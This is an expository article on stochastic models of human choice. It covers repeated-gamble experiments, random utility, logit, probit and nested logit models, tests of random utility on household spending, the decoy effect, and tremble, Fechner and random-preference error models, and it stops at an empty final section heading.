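# Stochastic models of human choice: how chance is built in, fitted to surveys and tested

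## Why models of human choice include chance

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. For example, someone may choose a sure payment over a lottery ticket, then choose the ticket when given the same offer twenty minutes later. A deterministic model predicts a single choice for each situation, so it doesn't allow for this variation. Economists, psychologists and researchers in transport and health therefore mostly use stochastic models, which give every option a probability.

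The basic quantity in a stochastic model is the choice probability, the chance that a person chooses a given option from a given set. If a commuter who could drive takes the bus on 70 of 100 similar mornings, their choice probability for the bus is about 0.7. This probability depends on all the available options, so a new tram line could change it.

Most of the classic evidence comes from gambles. A gamble is a list of possible payoffs with a probability for each, such as a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. To explain why people take some gambles and refuse others, economists give each outcome a utility, a number for how much a person values it. Suppose Ana's utilities are 0 for nothing, 6 for $4 and 10 for $10. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5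 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for Ana. She prefers $4 for certain, which has a utility of 6, even though the flip pays $5 on average.

Utility can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from choices. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati's history of two early experiments on the utility of money, gives the example of someone who finds a sure $600 exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000. If the utility of $500 is set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 must be 0.6. The two end points are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The method requires a person who is exactly indifferent, which turned out to be a problem because experimenters see only whether people accept or refuse a gamble, not whether they are indifferent.

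### The same gamble, offered again

Expected utility theory, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated it in 1944, treats a person's preferences as fixed. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee doubted that people were so consistent. In a 1949 experiment, published in 1951, they repeatedly made the same offers to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. Each offer was a card showing a hand of poker dice and a sum of money. A player who accepted rolled five dice, won the sum if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents otherwise. The players knew the odds and played for small amounts of real money.

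Mosteller and Nogee kept the hand the same, varied the prize, and called a player indifferent at the prize for which the player accepted the bet half the time. Let the utility of no change be 0, the utility of losing 5 cents be −1, and *p* be the chance of beating the hand. At the indifference prize *M*, accepting and refusing have the same expected utility, so *p* × u(*M*) − (1 − *p*) = 0, which gives u(*M*) = (1 − *p*)/*p*. For example, if the player beats the hand one time in three, u(*M*) = 2.

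Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, reproduces one player's answers to a hand of about that strength. The player always refused a prize of 5 or 7 cents and always accepted 16 cents, and the share of acceptances rose smoothly in between. The gamble breaks even, on average, at a prize of about 10 cents. One of the undergraduates answered so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could not draw a utility curve from the answers.

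Later experimenters mostly measured how often people change their answer when they see the same pair of gambles a second time. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave MBA students at the Wharton School 12 pairs of gambles, one to a page, and repeated one of the pairs. Of 348 students, 31.6% switched. Choosing at random would have produced 50%, and Camerer called the result "distressingly close" to that. Playing for money made no difference, and neither did the side of the page on which a gamble appeared.

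Students switched less often when the repeated pair came directly after the original (13.3%) than when up to three other pairs came in between (24.1%). The lower figure is based on only 30 students, four of whom switched, but the difference makes sense because people who remember their last answer can repeat it. Camerer also gave 80 students the chance to revise a choice once they knew which pair they would play, and two did. People seem to stand by an answer they have already given, but sometimes reach a different one when they have to work it out again.

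Repeating only one question per person gives limited evidence. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, repeated all 100 of their pairwise questions. Stott reports that 80 people answered them twice, 7 to 10 days apart, and changed about 25% of their answers. Individual rates ranged from 0% to 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, had 120 people answer 25 questions twice. On average, 21% of answers changed, with rates from 11% to 30% depending on the question.

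Across the eight experiments that Stott tabulates, the rate of changed answers runs from 12% to 33%. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden supplied one of the larger data sets in 1998, covering 92 people and 40 pairs of gambles in which neither gamble was plainly better. In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) count 676 changed answers out of 3,680 in that experiment, or 18.4%, and consider rates of 15% to 30% common.

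### What one contrary answer does to a deterministic model

Taken literally, a deterministic theory of choice implies that a person who is not exactly indifferent will make the same choice every time. Reversals on this scale contradict this prediction and make it impossible to fit such a theory to data in the usual way.

Researchers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the collected answers most probable. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. A deterministic model gives probability 1 to the option it predicts and 0 to every other, so a single wrong prediction makes the whole product zero. A theory that predicts 99 answers out of 100 correctly therefore has the same likelihood as one that predicts 50 correctly, so likelihood can't be used to rank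 them.

Now suppose that each theory gives a probability of 0.9 to the option it favours and 0.1 to the other. The theory with 99 correct answers gives the data a probability of about three in a million, and the theory with 50 correct answers gives them a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Both numbers are tiny because the list of answers is long, but comparing them now shows that the first theory fits the data far better.

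Any deterministic model, however sophisticated, predicts the same answer each time a question is asked. If a person gives two different answers to the same question, the model must get at least one of them wrong. When 25 of 100 repeated questions produce reversals, as happened on average in Orme and Hey's experiment, such a model can predict at most 175 of the 200 answers correctly.

People with fixed preferences could still reverse their choices between options they like equally. Some of the reversals are surely ties of this kind, because Camerer's students had no way to answer "either". But utility rises with money, so a player with fixed utilities can be indifferent at only one prize for any given hand of poker dice. Mosteller and Nogee's player wavered over a whole range of prizes. If indifference explained this, the player would not have cared about a few extra cents within that range,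 yet would have cared a great deal by the time the prize reached 16 cents.

The problem also arises outside gambles. Under the marginal value theorem, a deterministic rule from the study of animal behaviour, a forager should leave a food patch when the patch's yield falls below the average yield of the surroundings. A forager who follows this rule will always leave identical patches after the same amount of time. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from 39 people who collected milk in a computer game, 29 who collected berries, and eight rats that pressed a lever for sugar water. In all three data sets, the same individual left after different times in the same setting. A rule under which the probability of leaving rises as the yield falls was enough to account for this variation.

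### The S-shaped curve

Psychologists observed the smooth rise from "never" to "always" in judgements of physical size before anyone measured it in gambles. In an illustrative case, a person repeatedly lifts a 100-gram weight, then a comparison weight, and says which is heavier. The person will hardly ever call an 80-gram comparison heavier and will nearly always call a 120-gram one heavier. When both weigh 100 grams, the answers will split about evenly. A graph of the share of "heavier" answers against the comparison weight is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Judgements of the length of two lines give the same shape.

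According to Moscati, the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's comparative judgement fluctuates because of errors, distraction or changes in sensitivity. When a person compares two weights, each produces a sensation that varies around an average, and the person reports whichever sensation is stronger at that moment. The fluctuations almost never reverse the order when the two averages are far apart, but they determine the answer when the averages are close. Thurstone took the light that a person picked more than half the time to be the brighter one. Mosteller and Nogee applied this idea to money by placing indifference at the point where a person chose each option half the time.

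The curve predicts that people will answer a clear-cut question the same way nearly every time, and that their answers will vary more as the choice gets closer, approaching a coin flip. This fits the spread across questions in Ballinger and Wilcox's experiment, which a model with the same error rate for every question could not explain. The logit, the formula choice modellers use most, is one such S-shaped curve.

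### Chance in the person, or gaps in what the researcher knows

A model of choice may need probabilities only because the researcher lacks information, even if nothing inside the person is random. The economist Charles Manski set out the standard list of gaps in the researcher's knowledge in 1977. He assumed that the decision-maker knows every relevant utility and picks the option with the highest. The researcher, however, does not record some features of the options, such as how crowded the bus is. Tastes differ between people who look alike in the data. Measurements contain errors, as when commuters round their travel times to the nearest ten minutes. And researchers often have to use a stand-in for the variable they want, such as income in place of wealth.

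In *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, Konovalova and Pachur distinguish three sources of variability in people's choices: noise in internal processing (perception, memory, calculation), reactions to an uncertain environment, and errors in carrying out a choice, for instance under time pressure or out of boredom.

A single choice from each person cannot show whether the chance lies in people's behaviour or only in what the researcher doesn't know about them. Suppose half the commuters in a survey take the bus. Each commuter might choose at random every morning with even odds, or half might always take the bus because the stop is outside their door while the other half never do. Either way, the choice probability is 0.5 for a commuter the researcher knows nothing else about. Asking each commuter on two different days would separate these cases, because only random choosers would change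 their answers, and they would do so about half the time. Real people mix the two patterns, which makes lasting differences between them harder to identify.

Suppose a person answers the same question twice, choosing option A with probability *p* each time, and nothing carries over from the first answer to the second. The person chooses A and then B with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and B and then A with the same probability, so the two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 32% when it is 0.8 and 18% when it is 0.9. If the variability comes entirely from something fixed in the question that the researcher has overlooked, the two answers will always agree. A rate of disagreement between zero and 2*p*(1 − *p*) suggests a mixture of the two sources.

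In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) used this logic on a game with two slot machines. Eighty Arizona undergraduates took part, and Wang and Wilson kept the 65 who did clearly better than chance (including the rest did not change the main results). The computer dictated the first four plays of each game, so that Wang and Wilson controlled what a player had seen of each machine, and then the player chose freely. Unknown to the players, every game came up twice, several minutes apart, with the same four plays and the same payouts. Players met about 65 such pairs on average. The analysis covered only the first free choice in each game.

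Here *p* is the probability of choosing the machine with the lower average payout so far. It depends on how far apart the two averages are and on how often the player has tried each machine, so Wang and Wilson calculated 2*p*(1 − *p*), the rate of inconsistent choices expected from pure chance, separately for each combination and then averaged the results. In every condition, the observed rate was well above zero but reliably below the pure-chance rate. Some of what looks like noise must therefore be players responding to the payouts on the screen in a regular way that the model leaves out. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever an ex is inside. This behaviour is perfectly regular, but it looks like noise to a researcher who has not noticed the ex.

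To estimate the mixture, Wang and Wilson fitted a model with two noise terms. One takes the same value both times a player meets a game, and the other takes a new value each time. Both push players towards the worse machine, but the first leads them to choose it twice while the second leads them to choose inconsistently, so the two can be estimated separately. The first, stimulus-driven term accounted for 14.25% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 28.8%. They call the remaining 86% or so random.

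That 86% is only an upper bound, because "random" here means "did not repeat when the game repeated". Where players looked, how long they looked, whether they were fidgeting and what they remembered from earlier games could all affect a choice systematically, and the model would treat these effects as chance. The estimation method also tends to overstate the share due to chance. When Wang and Wilson simulated players with a known amount of frozen noise, the fitting procedure recovered only about 68% of its spread. The simplest correction, dividing the estimated spread by 0.68, would raise the stimulus-driven share from 14% to about 26%, near the top of the interval. The split also comes from a game in which trying the apparently worse machine can be useful later, so there is little reason to expect the same proportions when people choose between gambles or bus routes.

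## Random utility and the logit formula

In a random utility model, each option's utility is the sum of a measured part *V*, which depends on recorded features such as price and travel time, and a random part ε. The random part includes both chance and the effects of things nobody measured, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much each contributes to the variation in people's answers. The person picks the option with the highest total utility. For a commuter choosing between a car and a bus, the choice probability for the bus is the probability that *V*(bus) + ε(bus) exceeds *V*(car) + ε(car).

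The researcher must choose a distribution for ε before the model can give numbers. Normal errors give the probit model, while the logit comes from a less familiar distribution.

### Thurstone's normal errors

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. As with the lifted weights, the observer reports the stronger of two fluctuating impressions. In Thurstone's model, impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution around a typical value *S*, with a standard deviation σ that he called the discriminal dispersion. The difference between two normal variables is also normal, which gives

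*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

*x* is the value below which the standard normal distribution has a share equal to the share of judgements favouring sample 1, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, so *r* is positive. In the simplest version, *r* is zero and all the dispersions are equal and taken as the unit of measurement, so the formula becomes *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.4142*x*. If an observer prefers sample 1 in 76% of comparisons, *x* is about 0.71 and the samples are about one unit apart.

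Thurstone thought the same equation would usually work for a group of judges who each compare a pair once. McFadden (1976) states the point generally in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*. One person who draws fresh utilities for every choice produces the same probabilities as a population whose members have fixed but differing utilities and each choose once. Economists could therefore use a model of observers whose judgments vary and still assume that every consumer is perfectly consistent.

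With more than two options, probit probabilities have no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate an integral for each one. In 1976 McFadden considered this impractical for standard statistical methods with more than four options.

### Luce's ratios and the errors that produce them

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the choice probabilities. His 1959 axiom, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. If a commuter who can only drive or take the bus is twice as likely to drive, then driving must still be twice as likely as taking the bus after a train line opens.

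This requirement determines the form of the model. Any option can serve as a yardstick with the value 1, and every other option's value *v* is its odds against the yardstick. Since those odds are the same in every choice set, the choice probabilities in any set are proportional to the values. The probabilities sum to 1, so each one is the option's *v* divided by the sum of the values in that set.

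Luce's formula contains no errors. H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that some random utility model reproduces it, without constructing one, and the psychologist A. Marley later found a direct construction. McFadden then identified the errors that do the job, in work that he first circulated as *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). If the errors are independent and all have the same distribution, Luce's formula follows if and only if that distribution is the extreme-value distribution. Each *v* is then e raised to the power *V*, and the result is the logit:

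*P*(*j*) = e^*V*(*j*) / (e^*V*(1) + e^*V*(2) + … + e^*V*(*J*)).

Under the extreme-value distribution, the probability that an error falls below a number *z* is exp(−e^(−*z*)). The distribution's density looks like a normal curve with a longer right tail. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) give its mean as 0.58 and its variance as 1.65.

If option 1's total utility is *t*, option 2 falls short when its error is below *t* − *V*(2), which has probability exp(−e^*V*(2) × e^(−*t*)). The errors are independent, so the probability that all the rivals fall short is the product of such terms. Exponents add when exponentials are multiplied, so the product is exp(−*R* × e^(−*t*)), where *R* is the sum of e^*V* over the rivals. The probability density of option 1's total at *t* is e^*V*(1) × e^(−*t*) × exp(−e^*V*(1) × e^(−*t*)). Multiplying the two gives e^*V*(1) × e^(−*t*) × exp(−*T* × e^(−*t*)), where *T*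 is the sum of e^*V* over all the options. Integrating over every possible *t* gives the probability that option 1 is chosen, e^*V*(1)/*T*, which is the logit formula.

With normal errors, which give the probit model, the product doesn't simplify like this. The difference between the models hardly matters for a choice between two options, because logit and probit probabilities never differ by much more than two percentage points if the errors have the same spread. The logit is popular in large part because it is easy to compute.

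### Scale

Suppose a commuter's measured utilities are 1.0 for the bus, 1.5 for the train and 2.0 for the car. The exponentials are 2.72, 4.48 and 7.39, which sum to 14.59. Dividing each by the sum gives about 19% for the bus, 31% for the train and 51% for the car. (These add to 101% because of rounding.) Adding 10 to all three utilities would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the shares unchanged, so only differences in utility matter.

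The scale multiplies every measured utility before the formula is applied. At a scale of 1 the shares are those above. At a scale of 2 they become about 9%, 24% and 67%. At a scale of 10 the commuter drives more than 99% of the time, and at a scale of zero each option gets a third. A larger scale means less noise. The textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the error as π²/(6μ²), where μ is the scale, so doubling the scale cuts the variance to a quarter.

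Utilities of 2, 3 and 4 at a scale of 1 also give 9%, 24% and 67%. No number of observed choices can distinguish a commuter with these utilities from one with half the utilities and twice the scale, because the formula contains only the product of utility and scale. Researchers therefore usually set the scale to 1, so that each fitted utility represents this product. Thurstone similarly had to make one sample's value the zero point and its dispersion the unit.

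This makes it risky to compare fitted utilities between groups. Suppose that each extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.04 among younger commuters and by 0.02 among older ones. Younger commuters may dislike travelling twice as much, or their choices may be less noisy. Ratios within a group don't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies both utilities in the ratio by the same factor. If each extra dollar spent lowers the younger group's utility by 0.20, a minute is worth 20 cents to them, or $12 an hour. If it lowers the older group's utility by 0.10, they also value their time at $12 an hour, and the two groups differ only in how much the unrecorded influences matter relative to time and money.

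### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom is convenient when the set of options changes. If the car in the example breaks down, the bus and train shares keep their ratio and rise to 38% and 62%, so the researcher needs no new data. The axiom works poorly when a new option closely resembles an old one.

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the standard example. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, and commuters don't care about colour. The two buses must have equal shares, and by the axiom the car and the blue bus must still have equal shares, so each option gets one third. The logit therefore predicts that a sixth of all commuters switch from car to bus, whereas one would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to get a quarter each. If three quarters had driven at the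 start, the logit would predict a fall to 60%.

The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. McFadden illustrates it with a child's choice between a pony and a bicycle. Offering a second bicycle in another colour should hardly tempt a child who wanted the pony.

The fault lies in the assumption that the errors are independent. Some commuters drive because the bus stop is far from home. If the researcher hasn't recorded that distance, it belongs in the random part of both buses' utilities. The logit instead gives the red bus its own independent error, so adding the red bus raises the predicted probability that a commuter takes a bus. Replacing extreme-value errors with independent normal ones doesn't help, because three equally attractive options with independent errors from the same distribution always get a third each. McFadden argues that any formula based only on average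 utilities has this problem, because average utilities don't show how similar two options are.

The logit's prediction can be right. Betancourt points out that an extra bus could well attract drivers if it shortened the wait or freed up seats.

### Nested logit and correlated errors

McFadden's 1976 survey listed as an open problem how to find error distributions that allow for similarity between options and still give a simple formula. Nested logit is one solution. The researcher puts similar options into groups called nests, and a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how independent the errors within a nest are. At λ = 1 the errors are independent and the model is the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0 they become nearly identical. The correlation between two errors in the same nest is 1 − λ².

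The choice probability is the product of two logits. The first is within the nest, where each option's share is proportional to e^(*V*/λ). The second is between the nest and the other options, with the nest's utility equal to λ × ln(the sum of e^(*V*/λ) over its members). If the car and both buses have *V* = 0, the bus nest has a utility of λ × ln 2, or about 0.69λ, and the car has a utility of 0.

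| λ | Correlation between the buses' errors | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48% | 26% |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 50% | 25% |

The researcher has to choose the nests in advance, and it isn't always obvious which options belong together. A tram could go with the train because both run on rails, or with the bus because both stop on the street. Luce's constant ratios still hold inside each nest.

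Probit can handle similar options without nests, because its normal errors can have any pattern of correlations. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a workable way to estimate such a model and called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". With a correlation of 0.9 between the two buses' errors, probit gives the car about 45%, as does nested logit with the same correlation. The correlations can also come from differences in taste. In the pony example, people who like animals more than machines will prefer the pony to both bicycles, so the bicycles' utilities rise and fall together across the population. Mixed logit adds such differences in taste to the logit.

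### What no random utility model allows

Even when its errors can be correlated in any way, a random utility model can't fit all data, because adding an option can never raise another option's share. Suppose the car is added to a choice between bus and train. In any draw of the utilities where the train has the highest of the three, it also has a higher utility than the bus. The train's choice probability can therefore only stay the same or fall when the car is added. This argument works for every distribution of errors and requires only that the utilities of the bus and the train don't change when the car is added.

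Block and Marschak found further conditions in 1960. Suppose people choose option A over option B half the time, and A's share drops to 30% when either C or D is added. Since each option alone lowers A's share by 20 points, the two together can lower it by at most 40 points, to 10%. A share of 5% with all four options available would contradict every random utility model, even though adding an option never raised A's share.

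The Block and Marschak inequalities require that such sums, which alternately subtract and add back A's shares in larger and larger sets, never fall below zero. Under a random utility model, each sum is a probability. In the example, 50% − 30% − 30% + A's share among all four is the probability that A beats B but loses to both C and D. If A's share among all four were 5%, this probability would be −5%. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they hold for every set of options, some random utility model fits the probabilities exactly.

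Data on pairs alone can also rule out the whole class. Consider the chances of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any single ranking contains at most two of these preferences, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Three probabilities of 70% would break this limit, but three of 60% would not, even though people would then mostly choose in a circle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. A population split evenly between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produces such a circle, with each of the three probabilities equal to two thirds.

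Random variation in preferences is unremarkable in a population but harder to accept in one sensible person. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, give the example of a politician who speaks as a committed Republican or a committed socialist depending on the toss of a coin. Such behaviour fits a random utility model perfectly. Among 26 participants in two earlier experiments, they found four whose choices fitted a random utility model but broke even the weakest probabilistic version of transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Passing a test of random utility therefore doesn't establish that an individual has coherent preferences.

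### A test on household spending

McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter extended the conditions to choices from any collection of sets. In practice, however, researchers have only estimated shares, and sampling error alone can make these violate a condition slightly. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a statistical test that allows for this error. They applied it to British household spending, where the options are all the baskets of goods a household can afford.

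Two years are enough to show how the test works. Suppose some baskets are cheaper in the first year and others in the second. A consistent household might buy a basket in year 1 that it could have afforded with money to spare in year 2. It can't also buy a basket in year 2 that it could have afforded with money to spare in year 1, because each purchase would then show that it preferred that basket to the other. The survey interviews different households each year, so no household can be observed making both purchases. But if every household were consistent and tastes in the population hadn't changed, the shares making each kind of purchase couldn't add up to more than 100%. If 60% make the first kind in year 1 and 50% make the second kind in year 2, and tastes haven't changed, at least 10% of the population must be inconsistent.

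The number of such conditions grows very quickly as years are added. Kitamura and Stoye divide each year's affordable baskets into patches, according to which other years a basket would also have been affordable in. They list every pattern of patches that a consistent household could choose across the years. The longest list, for 1989 to 1995 with five categories of goods, has 336,467 patterns. If a random utility model generated the data, the observed shares are a mixture of these patterns. The test measures how far the observed shares lie from the nearest such mixture, and uses resampling to judge whether sampling error could produce a gap that large.

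The data covered 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child, from 1975 to 1999. Kitamura and Stoye tested blocks of seven or eight consecutive years, with spending divided into three, four or five categories. The estimated shares usually broke the conditions, but never by a statistically significant amount. The *p*-values, which give the chance of a gap at least this large if the model is true, ranged from 0.13 to 1. In the block from 1984 to 1991, for example, shares that should add up to no more than 1 added up to 1.006. Kitamura and Stoye think such tiny violations are common because the true shares from two similar years sum to just under 1, so small errors in the estimates easily push the total above 1.

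A failure to reject could also mean that the test is weak. In simulations with three budgets, Kitamura and Stoye generated data from three populations that no random utility model can describe. With 1,000 households per budget, the test rejected the model in at least 97% of runs for each population. With 100 households, it rejected the model in a third of runs or fewer for two of the populations. The real survey was reassuringly large, with 715 to 1,509 households a year, but there was little to test in some blocks of years. For 1993 to 1999, with three categories of goods, the budgets overlapped so little that there were only nine patches and three consistent patterns. The result shows that consumers with stable and very diverse tastes could have produced this spending, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular household behaves that way.

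### The decoy effect

The strongest evidence against random utility comes from experiments that add an option almost nobody wants. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people choose an option more often when the set also contains a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. The psychologist Dan Ariely illustrates this with subscriptions to *The Economist*. Of 100 students offered online access for $59 or print and online access for $125, 32 chose print and online. A second group of 100 students also saw an offer of print alone for $125. Nobody took it, but 84 chose print and online, an increase of 52 percentage points. No random utility model with fixed utilities allows an added option to raise another option's share. People who deliberately mix their choices can also break this rule, but the decoy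 effect doesn't require them to want a mix.

Some defenders question how general the effect is. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared reliably when a table of numbers described the options, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of them or experienced them directly. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy should work only when people notice that it is inferior and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options. Both sides accept that many real choices won't show the effect.

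Other defenders accept the results but argue that the decoy provides information. A student who sees print alone at $125 may conclude that the print edition is worth a lot, and so value the combined package more. In that case the utilities have changed, and the rule about added options no longer applies. Betancourt likewise cautions that utilities can depend on the number of options and the order in which people see them. But if utilities may change in any way whenever the set of options changes, no data could contradict the model. The defence can be tested only if the researcher specifies in advance what people learn from each set.

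Many applied researchers keep the logit or nested logit because travellers rarely face a route that is worse than another in every respect. This argument is weaker for surveys. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options described by a few varied features. These features are usually presented in a table, the format in which decoys have worked best.

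## Trembles, noisy comparisons and shifting preferences in choices between gambles

Random utility models don't specify how chance enters a choice. People might know what they want but pick the wrong option by accident, they might misjudge how much better one option is, or their tastes might change from day to day. Researchers have compared these explanations mostly with gambles, because they know every prize and probability and can construct pairs in which one gamble is better in every respect.

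Consider a choice between $10 for certain and a coin flip that pays $4 or $16. Both are worth $10 on average, so the choice depends only on a person's attitude to risk. Economists usually describe this attitude with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *r*. It sets the curvature of the utility function:

u(*x*) = (*x*^(1 − *r*) − 1)/(1 − *r*), or ln *x* when *r* = 1.

At *r* = 0, every dollar adds the same utility, so the person cares only about the average payoff. When *r* is above 0, an extra dollar adds less utility to a large prize than to a small one, and the higher *r* is, the more money the person gives up on average to avoid risk. Suppose Maya's *r* is 0.5, which makes her utility 2√*x* − 2. The sure $10 gives her a utility of 4.32. The coin flip gives her 2 or 6, an average of 4, so she prefers the $10 by 0.32.

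### One pair through three models

In the tremble model, Maya knows what she prefers but picks the other option by mistake with a fixed probability *e*. Writing U for expected utility, the model gives

*P*(A) = 1 − *e* if U(A) > U(B), and *P*(A) = *e* if U(A) < U(B).

If *e* is 16%, she takes the $10 84% of the time.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used this model to compare theories of choice across 23 data sets. Earlier tests had usually just counted the answers that agreed with a theory. The tremble model also predicts how the answers that disagree should be distributed. Suppose a theory implies that anyone who prefers the safer option in one pair also prefers it in another. Someone who picks the safer option in only one of the two pairs must have made exactly one mistake. The pattern "safe, then risky" therefore has the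 same probability as "risky, then safe", *e*(1 − *e*), whatever share of people prefer safety. If one pattern turns up much more often than the other, that counts against the theory even if most answers agree with it.

Orme and Hey instead assumed that people make an error when they compare the two expected utilities. A person chooses A if U(A) − U(B) + ε is above zero, which gives

*P*(A) = *F*(U(A) − U(B)),

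where *F* is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. Models of this type are called Fechner models, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, and the logit for two options is one of them. The error matters most when the options are close in value, in line with the evidence that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024) review in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*. With a logit scale of 5, Maya's preference of 0.32 again gives 84%.

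Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out the random preference model for gambles in 1995. In this model, Maya's tastes vary from choice to choice, but she never makes a mistake. She draws a new value of *r* each time, so *P*(A) is the probability of drawing an *r* at which U(A) > U(B). Anyone with *r* above zero prefers the sure $10. If Maya's *r* is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, she has an 84% chance of choosing the sure $10.

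All three models can therefore reproduce Maya's answers to this one question, but with the same settings they make different predictions for other pairs. The table gives the probability that she chooses the first option in each pair.

| First option | Second option | Tremble | Fechner | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | Coin flip: $4 or $16 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| $9.50 for certain | Coin flip: $4 or $16 | 84% | 69% | 69% |
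| $5 for certain | Coin flip: $4 or $16 | 16% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Coin flip: $4 or $16 | Coin flip: $4 or $15 | 84% | 65% | 100% |

In the tremble model, Maya takes $5 over a far more attractive coin flip as often as she errs in a close call. In the other two models, her chance of choosing each option depends on how close the options are. Their predictions are nearly the same for the first three pairs but differ in the last row.

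### Options that are worse in every respect

One gamble dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely to. A coin flip that pays $4 or $16 dominates one that pays $4 or $15. Nobody who likes money should choose the second, whatever their attitude to risk, so the random preference model predicts that nobody will. The tremble model predicts mistakes in 16% of these choices, the same rate as in other choices.

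The Fechner model predicts an error rate of 35%, more than twice its rate for the original pair. An extra dollar on a $15 prize adds only 0.13 to Maya's expected utility, and the model measures a choice's difficulty only by the size of the utility difference. It doesn't account for how easily people can see that $16 beats $15.

Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, tested these predictions in an experiment where people answered each problem twice. The tremble model generally did poorly. The Fechner model predicted more violations of dominance than people committed, and the random preference model could not explain the few they did commit.

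Violations are only rare when the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered people these two gambles:

| | Low prizes | High prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 5% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $91, 92% chance of $99 |
| Gamble 2 | 2% chance of $6, 3% chance of $8 | 95% chance of $99 |

Gamble 2 is better, because both gambles can be made from a 5% chance of $6 and a 95% chance of $99. Raising part of the $6 chance to $8 gives gamble 2, and lowering part of the $99 chance to $91 gives gamble 1. Most people chose gamble 1, perhaps because two of its three listed prizes are high. None of the three noise models can produce this result if the underlying theory respects dominance, because each predicts that people will choose the better gamble at least half the time. The theory of how people value gambles has to change, for example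 by allowing people to weigh each listed prize separately.

For the rare mistakes in easy comparisons, a small tremble on top of random preferences is enough. If *q* is the probability that Maya's tastes favour A at the moment of choice, then

*P*(A) = (1 − *e*)*q* + *e*(1 − *q*).

With a tremble of 2%, she picks the dominated coin flip 2% of the time and the sure $10 about 83% of the time. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (1998), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted combinations of the three models to the choices of 92 people who each faced 90 pairs. The best combination was random preferences with a tremble and rank-dependent theory, a version of expected utility in which people can give an outcome more or less weight than its probability. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, which suggests they are partly slips by people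 still getting used to the task.

The best noise model may also differ from person to person. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, fitted the tremble and Fechner models separately to each of Orme and Hey's 80 participants, combining each model with nine theories of how people value gambles. Under the tremble model, if a theory gets *m* of a participant's *N* answers wrong, the most likely tremble rate is *m*/*N*. The best parameters are those that minimise *m*, whether the wrong answers came in close or easy choices.

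The tremble model generally fitted better in this comparison, after a penalty for extra parameters. The search routine for the tremble could miss the best fit, so the comparison may understate its lead. But the better noise model varied between people, and for many of them the same one did better with nearly every theory. For two of the first four participants, all nine tremble versions beat all nine Fechner versions, while for another participant eight of the nine best versions were Fechner models. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best model for everybody would be seriously misleading. Their result is compatible with Loomes and Sugden's, because a tremble model whose rate varies between people can fit each person's answers tolerably and still mispredict which questions produce the errors.

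### When the more cautious person gambles more

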